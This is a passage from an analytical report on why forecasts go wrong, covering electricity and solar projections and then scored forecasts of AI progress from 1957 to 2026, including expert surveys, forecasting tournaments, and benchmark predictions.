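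The rule exists because Congress uses the baseline to measure what new laws would cost. Suppose renewing an expiring tax credit would cost $10 billion. The renewal bill is shown as costing $10 billion if the baseline assumes the credit will expire, but it appears to cost nothing if the baseline already assumes renewal. A baseline that predicts badly can therefore be better for measuring the cost of a bill.

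An energy agency has a similar reason to show governments where their present policies lead. These projections tend to be too low while governments keep strengthening their support for a technology, as the IEA's were for solar power. They will tend to be too high when governments withdraw support, as the United States did for solar power in 2025.

The rule can't be the only cause of low projections, because forecasters who were free to anticipate new policies also underestimated solar power.

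### Fixed planning cycles and single numbers

When a plan runs for a fixed period, an error in its assumed growth rate makes the forecast worse each year. Suppose something doubles every two years, but a planner assumes it will keep rising by the same amount as in the last year of data. If the data are a year old when a five-year plan begins, the plan's final year is six years beyond the data, and the forecast for that year is about 66% too low. A planner who makes the same mistake but revises the plan every year never has to rely on a forecast more than two years beyond the data, which is at most 21% too low.

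This is plausible for five-year plans and long construction programmes. It doesn't explain the errors of NERC or the IEA, because both published new figures every year. Frequent revision helps only if people can wait for the next edition before committing money.

Organisations also like to agree on one number. Armstrong suggests that they dislike discussing uncertainty, and cites a survey of published metals forecasts from 1910 to 1939 in which only 22% mentioned it explicitly. A single number can be too low even if nobody is biased. Suppose half of a committee expects no growth for ten years, the other half expects 40% a year, and both views are equally likely to be right.

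| Assumption | Level after 10 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| No growth | 100 |
| 20% a year, the agreed compromise | 619 |
| 40% a year | 2,893 |
| Average of the two possible outcomes | 1,496 |

The committee splits the difference between the growth rates and arrives at 619, which is less than half of the average outcome. The compromise has some logic, because 619 is about the same number of doublings from either extreme, but it is a poor guide to how much capacity to build, since neither half of the committee expects anything like it. Publishing both possibilities would be more useful.

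### When building below expected demand is sensible

A planner with accurate probabilities may still choose to build less than expected demand. Suppose a company must decide how many megawatts of capacity to build, and demand is equally likely to be 100, 150, 200, 300 or 500 megawatts. Expected demand is the average, 250 megawatts. Each unused megawatt costs the company $2 million, and each megawatt of unmet demand costs it $1 million in lost business.

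The company should add another megawatt as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste. Between 100 and 150 megawatts, there is an 80% chance that customers will need each extra megawatt and a 20% chance that it will stand idle. The expected saving is $0.8 million and the expected waste is $0.4 million, so building is worthwhile. Between 150 and 200, the chance that customers will need it falls to 60%. The expected saving is then $0.6 million and the expected waste is $0.8 million, so the company should stop at 150.

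The table shows the expected total cost of several choices. The last column reverses the two costs, with unused capacity at $1 million per megawatt and a shortage at $3 million.

| Capacity built (MW) | Average unused | Average shortage | Expected cost if idle capacity is worse | Expected cost if a shortage is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 150 | $150m | $450m |
| 150 | 10 | 110 | **$130m** | $340m |
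| 200 | 30 | 80 | $140m | $270m |
| 250 | 60 | 60 | $180m | $240m |
| 300 | 90 | 40 | $220m | **$210m** |
| 500 | 250 | 0 | $500m | $250m |

In the first case the best choice is 40% below expected demand, and in the second it is 20% above. An outsider who saw only the 150 megawatts might conclude that the company didn't understand growth, even though it knew the probabilities exactly.

This helps to explain why institutions make opposite mistakes. American utilities in the 1960s had a duty to supply everyone, so a blackout was worse for them than a spare power station. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson also argued in 1962 that a company can profit from owning too much capital if its regulator allows it a fixed return on that capital. After the cancellations of the 1970s and 1980s, regulators were more likely to make utilities pay for surplus power stations themselves, and Hudson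 noticed that utilities now had a reason to forecast low.

Unequal costs should affect how much a company builds, not how much demand it expects. If planners lower the forecast to justify a smaller plant, other people who use that forecast will inherit the bias without knowing it. The explanation also doesn't apply well to the IEA or the US Energy Information Administration, which own no power stations and so lose no money on idle ones.

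Forecasters have reputations to protect. If they are all wrong together, people tend to blame events, but a forecaster who is wrong alone looks incompetent. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after accounting for accuracy. Forecasters at energy agencies may well face the same pressure, though the study did not cover them.

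Moving towards other people's forecasts is also often good practice. In eight studies that Armstrong reviewed, averaging two forecasts made by different methods gave errors 6.6% smaller, on average, than those of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps when the forecasts have different errors, but it can't correct an outdated assumption that everybody shares. A wish to stay near the consensus can explain why bad forecasts change slowly, but not why they were too high for nuclear power and too low for solar.

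### The case for damping a trend

Expecting growth to slow can also be good statistics. A damped trend continues the recent trend but weakens it each year. Suppose something has just grown by 40%, and a forecaster multiplies its growth rate, measured in logarithms, by 0.8 each year. After h years, the total growth in logarithms is

ln(1.4) × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^h).

The sum in brackets approaches 4 as h increases, so the forecast levels off at about 3.8 times the present value.

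| Years ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 40% a year | 140 | 274 | 538 | 2,893 |
| Damped growth rate | 131 | 193 | 247 | 332 |
| Straight line, repeating the last increase | 129 | 186 | 243 | 386 |

The damped forecast stays within 4% of the straight line for the first five years, so it is almost impossible to tell from the published curve alone whether the forecaster ignored compounding or understood it and expected growth to slow.

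Damping has a good record. Armstrong found that 25 years of research on sophisticated extrapolation methods had produced almost no gain in accuracy, with damping as one exception. His evidence included a forecasting competition that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran on 1,001 series of past data. Makridakis later organised larger competitions, with 3,003 series in 2000 and 100,000 in 2018. Damped trends remained hard to beat, and the organisers' benchmark in 2018 was an average of three simple methods, including a damped trend.

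These competitions mostly used business and economic data, and their forecasts extended no more than a few years ahead. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about a technology that may grow for decades. Farmer and Lafond found that costs kept falling at close to their old rates for many years, so heavy damping would have made most forecasts of those costs worse.

The right amount of damping is also hard to know in advance. A factor of 0.8, applied to the 7.1% annual growth in American electricity demand before 1973, would have given a forecast of a 28% rise over the next ten years. Demand actually rose by 29%, or 2.6% a year, so the damped forecast would have saved the utilities from overbuilding. The same factor applied to growth of 36% a year, the long-run average for solar additions, gives a threefold increase in ten years. If growth continues at 36%, the increase will be nearly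 22-fold and the damped forecast will be seven times too low.

### Why the ceiling is hard to find

Forecasters would know how much to damp a trend if they knew where it would level off. Early data cannot tell them. Take an exponential, E, that starts at 1 and grows by 40% a year. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of K has the value

E / (1 + E/K).

The two curves therefore differ by a factor of 1 + E/K, where E is the value of the exponential and K is the ceiling. They differ by 1% when the exponential reaches 1% of the ceiling, and by a factor of 10 when it reaches nine times the ceiling. The table uses a ceiling of 1,000.

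| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 56.7 | 53.7 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 218 | 179 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 837 | 456 | 1.84 |
| 27 | 8,820 | 898 | 9.82 |

A planner in year 8 has nine annual figures, and the curves have never differed by more than 1.5%. If the figures are accurate to within 5%, which is more accurate than the published totals for solar capacity are, they fit a ceiling of 1,000, a ceiling of 10,000 and no ceiling. But the planner's decision about a power station that will run until year 27 depends on which of the three is right.

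Four more years of data don't help much. By year 12 the S-curve is almost 6% below the exponential, but a single year of 33% growth instead of 40% would leave the exponential 5% lower, so the planner can't tell whether the slowdown is permanent or just one bad year. The gap is still small because an S-curve's underlying growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has used up. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate.

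Some psychologists think that people underestimate exponential growth partly because they have learned that real growth usually levels off. This may be true in everyday life, but it does not explain all the errors in the laboratory, because Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the growth would continue unchecked.

### Direct evidence and plausible guesses

Only one of these explanations, the assumption of unchanged policy, is supported by direct evidence that it causes institutions' forecasting errors. Agencies publish the assumption, anyone can check which policies changed, and the errors are often in the direction those changes would produce. The evidence for exponential growth bias comes from well-controlled experiments on students and online volunteers. Its effect on official forecasts is plausible but untested. Incremental budgeting has good statistical support, but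 as an account of what governments spend rather than what they expect.

The mathematics of unequal costs is certain, but the historical evidence that they shaped institutions' plans is only suggestive. To show that a particular utility built too much or too little for this reason, a researcher would need to know the probabilities its planners had in mind, and institutions seldom publish those. The effects of planning cycles and of pressure to agree are even harder to separate from everything else that happens inside an organisation.

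Damping improves many forecasts, but that doesn't show that agencies flattened their curves for statistical reasons. Records of what their models produced before adjustment would help settle this. How forecasters respond to their mistakes is also evidence. Someone who damps a trend out of caution should damp it less after several forecasts in a row have turned out too low. The IEA's solar projections remained too low for more than a decade, which looks more like assumption drag than caution.

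## Forecasts of artificial intelligence by programmes and expert surveys, 1957 to 2026

For most of the field's history, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had no agreed measure of progress, so they could not extrapolate from past trends as forecasters of electricity demand and solar power could. They had to judge how hard the remaining problems were, and the first generation greatly underestimated the difficulty.

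### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, told a conference what he expected computers to do within ten years. He had some reason for confidence, because he and his colleague Allen Newell had helped write a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made similar forecasts a decade later.

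| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had posed it |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed; critics still dispute later examples |
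| 1957 | Simon | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1990 to 2000 | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, quoted in *Life* | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years" | 1973–1978 | Missed |

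Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, but his 1967 forecast comes from his own book.

Computers took forty years to beat the best human chess players, rather than the ten Simon had predicted. Chess was also the only item on his list with a good measure of progress, because players have numerical ratings and programs can earn them too. By the 1980s, programs' ratings were rising steadily as computers got faster. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extended the trend and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Music and psychology, which were also on Simon's list, had no comparable scale, so nobody could have forecast progress in them the same way.

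### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Two governments later committed large sums to projects based on similar expectations. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The early plans included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

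The engineers also aimed to build a machine that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. Even the lower figure required speed to increase a thousandfold in ten years, or to double every year.

The project spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. It produced five parallel computers and an operating system for them, and trained many researchers, but it did not build the machines described in the early plans. Japanese computer makers showed little interest in the results, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The planners had expected exponential growth in the performance of their own machines but underestimated it in other computers. General-purpose computers from American companies had meanwhile become fast enough to make the special hardware unnecessary.

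The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years and had spent about $1 billion by 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme. It chose three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

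In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour. Two years later it could reach 20 kilometres an hour on a straight road with no obstacles. DARPA ended the vehicle project before the end of the 1980s. Driverless vehicles first completed a long desert course in 2005, in a DARPA race held more than ten years after the programme closed. The pilot's assistant never entered service. But planning software that grew out of related DARPA work helped the military schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War, and officials claimed that it repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years.

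Both programmes set targets rather than making forecasts, but the targets show what the planners thought was feasible. As with the US Air Force's studies, success would have been weak evidence of foresight. Failure is more informative, because the planners were wrong even with money to pursue their targets. Their mistake was to expect a thousandfold gain in speed to bring a similar advance in what software could do, rather than to assume linear progress.

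### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

These forecasts could be unusually bad examples that people remember because they failed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a broader sample of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Predictions whose dates had already passed were similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

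In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace showed that the comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data didn't record who was an expert. They had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. This could count an expert who used a model as a non-expert, or a journalist who quoted an expert as an expert.

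The error doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, because that result doesn't depend on dividing the predictions into groups. But people choose whether to publish a prediction, and someone who expects human-level AI in 2150 has little reason to write about it. A collection of published statements will therefore contain too many early dates. The obvious remedy is to choose the people first and then ask all of them for a prediction.

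### The researcher surveys

Grace has led four such surveys for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones covered six publication venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all of the 2016 questions, so the two sets of answers are comparable. Another team ran a survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so most of its results are hard to compare with the others.

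The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead answered a question about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

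| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last round appeared only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the dates for that round and puts the 2022 date at 2059. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treated 2047 as the latest result, a median that was then two and a half years old.

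Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, which moved the expected date from 2061 to 2042. The 18-year wait is within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found, but the researchers did not follow the pattern of forecasters who keep the wait constant and postpone the date. A constant wait of 45 years would have moved the date to 2069.

Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Every revision has been towards an earlier date, much as every revision of the American electricity forecasts was downward. The next one may go the same way, but three revisions, one of them by only a year or two, are far too few to establish a pattern.

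Low response rates are another reason for caution. For the latest round, Grace and colleagues wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They removed some of these replies because they had invited the wrong people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In the 2023 round, the team found that most groups they could check had responded at similar rates, but this comparison can't show whether people with unusual opinions about AI were more likely to answer. According to Portfolio, the team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed.

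### How the team combined the answers

Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the researchers' forecasts reaches a 50% probability, not the median of their individual answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

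Suppose there were only two researchers, one expecting HLMI soon and the other expecting a long wait.

| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Second researcher | 2% | 4% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 26% | 47% | 54% | 75% |

The averaged curve passes 50% after a little under 30 years. The midpoint between the two researchers' 50% dates is 55 years, so the method of combining their forecasts changes the result by more than two decades. The averaged curve is a reasonable summary of their disagreement, but neither researcher thinks 30 years is the most likely wait, so it would be inaccurate to report that "researchers expect HLMI in 30 years".

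The analyst must also choose how to fit the curves. Each person gave three points, but a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so the curve usually misses at least one point, and the analyst must decide which misses matter most. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

A table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 100 years as the median answer in 2016 for a 50% chance of full automation, but the average of the fitted curves reached 50% only after about 122 years. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the question, because the average also includes people who answered a differently worded version.

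### How wording changes the dates

The team asked some researchers how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities questions). It asked others for the probability that HLMI would exist after a set number of years (the fixed-years questions). A person with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve either way, but answers to the fixed-years questions tended to imply later dates.

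Schonger and Sele's students likewise expected faster growth when asked for a date instead of a quantity, and their dates were more accurate. Nobody yet knows the correct date for HLMI, so we can't tell from the survey which wording gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues used both and combined the results.

The choice between HLMI and full automation affects the forecast date much more. In the latest round, the date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, a gap of 56 years. In 2022 the gap was about a century. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation.

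*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. The earlier questions are a more likely reason. Researchers in this group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

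Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. The survey team has said it doesn't know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, a government that plans around 2042 is relying on the answers to one wording, when the answers to the other put the date at the end of the century.

### Scoring the nearer milestones

The surveys also asked about dozens of narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast in 2016 have now passed. The table compares the median forecasts from that round with what happened.

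| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late; people still won that year's contest against programs |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals, though not in the tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | Disputed |
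| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Late; robots in 2024 could fold mixed laundry, but much more slowly |
| Write simple algorithms in clear Python code | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |

The StarCraft forecast was for a program that could beat the very best players half the time while watching the screen. In 2019 the program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, and newspapers reported that it had mastered the game. But it received data about the units directly, and it had not shown that it could beat the very best players that often. If AlphaStar's result counts, the milestone came three years earlier than forecast, though the program had not met the forecast's exact terms.

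The essay milestone is almost as hard to date. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 Herbold and colleagues found that teachers rated its argumentative essays above those of school students. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, a forecast made in mid-2016 for 2026 is correct if the event happened between early 2023 and early 2029. The forecast is therefore correct if the achievement is dated to the study, but not if it is dated to ChatGPT's release.

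Of the six tasks with median forecast dates up to 2026, three were achieved by those dates, two were late and one is disputed. This is about what accurate medians would produce, since half of all events should come after their median date. Six is a small sample, and a different selection from the dozens of tasks could look better or worse, but these results don't suggest that researchers were generally too cautious about the near future. They expected progress on writing and code too late, and were too optimistic about a robot handling clothes.

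The Putnam forecast, which gave a date of 2050, was much worse. The competition is for university students in North America, and its problems are so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025, 25 years before the forecast date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper. The best student had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, which leaves some doubt about the result, but far too little to make 2050 plausible.

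In 2023, according to VentureBeat, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, within 27 years. The Putnam result two years later made both dates look much too late.

Other forecasts from that round reach their target date in 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50% chance for each of two achievements by then: AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and it could write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Both forecasts will be hard to score without agreement on how secure the website must be and which listeners the song must fool.

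Even for mathematics, the median forecast alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been by the early arrival. Researchers who gave a 50% chance by 2050 might also have given a 20% chance by 2025, in which case they were unlucky, or a 1% chance, in which case they made a serious error of judgement.

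## Scored forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, several groups collected fuller probability forecasts about AI, mostly on questions whose answers would be known within a few years.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level. Contestants used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, to give a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000.

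| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both language results were in the far tails of the contestants' distributions. The contestants had expected about 52% on MATH in 2025, and AI almost reached that level three years early. Some contestants complained that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. The group had put the chance of exceeding 50.3% at about a quarter, even by 2026.

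The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google published on the day the forecast was due. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single year's score can therefore depend heavily on one paper, but this doesn't explain the errors in the later forecasts. By late 2024 the best models were scoring about 95%.

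In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt concluded that experts could forecast well when they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right, though two questions are very few to judge from.

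### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the US-based Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month process with four stages. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known.

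The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
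| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

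Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. The superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high.

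The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean technology, so their better AI forecasts may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

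Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, and simple baselines do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change baseline but not the trend baseline.

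The institute had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. So far it has not, because participants who forecast the near future well held much the same range of views on the risk of human extinction as those who forecast it badly. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

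### How much four AI questions can show

If the four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Odds that low would then be overwhelming evidence of bias.

But the results were not independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would be wrong on every question. If the four always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four would be no smaller than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for superforecasters and 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for experts. The true figures must lie between these and the ones that assume independence. The evidence still counts against the superforecasters, but it is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

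*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that specialists disagree about the forecasting errors since 2022. Some treat them as one large correlated failure and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method, making small adjustments to a historical base rate, works badly for AI. They think people did better by reasoning from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it.

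Later forecasts can help settle this. If people simply misjudged how fast language models were improving in 2022, their errors should shrink once they have seen the results, but if the method is at fault, the errors should continue in the same direction.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. During that time OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best scores on two of the benchmarks considerably. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

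| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
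| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and flawed tests may explain part of it. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026 and found flawed tests in at least 59% of them. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that flawed problems were keeping scores at 80%.

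The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of almost two after a year. AI Digest supplied an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low. Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

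They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas. The ratings rose for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%) and for model autonomy (65%). OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, before the year ended. The median forecasts for the other three have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

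The benchmark forecasts look better than those of 2021 and 2022, but that doesn't prove that forecasters in general had learned. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They would probably have made high forecasts in 2022 as well. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead doesn't show which group is right about 2030.

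### The grading of "AI 2027"

Some people in the survey had already publicly predicted rapid progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey.

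AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of the year. By the end of the year, the best SWE-bench Verified score was 80.9%, and the best OSWorld score had passed 65%, but later than predicted. AI 2027's own review of its 2025 predictions, in early 2026, found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, anything the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

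Self-graded forecasts deserve some suspicion, as Hines's experience showed, but these authors judged their own too aggressive. When they published the scenario, several of them expected its main events to come later than 2027, so it was never quite their median forecast. The result still shows that people who extrapolate rapid growth in AI can overshoot, in the same year that others underestimated AI revenue by half.

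### Dates for general AI

Metaculus has long-running questions on when "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system" will arrive. In late July 2026, its forecasters' median dates were August 2028 and October 2032, respectively. In the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, they had been about 2026 and the early 2030s. Forecasters therefore pushed back their date for weakly general AI by about two years while AI systems went from failing most school competition problems to winning olympiad gold.

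The wording of the questions explains much of this. To count as weakly general, a single system must do well on two written tests, learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within a set amount of play, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The Turing test is modelled on a contest that no longer runs. AI companies have little reason to arrange these demonstrations, so their models can improve greatly without settling the question. While the question stays open, its median date has to move later once the old one is close. The stricter question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, which depends on progress in robotics.

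The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence and the median superforecaster gave 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score these dates yet, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

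### Extrapolating the task horizon

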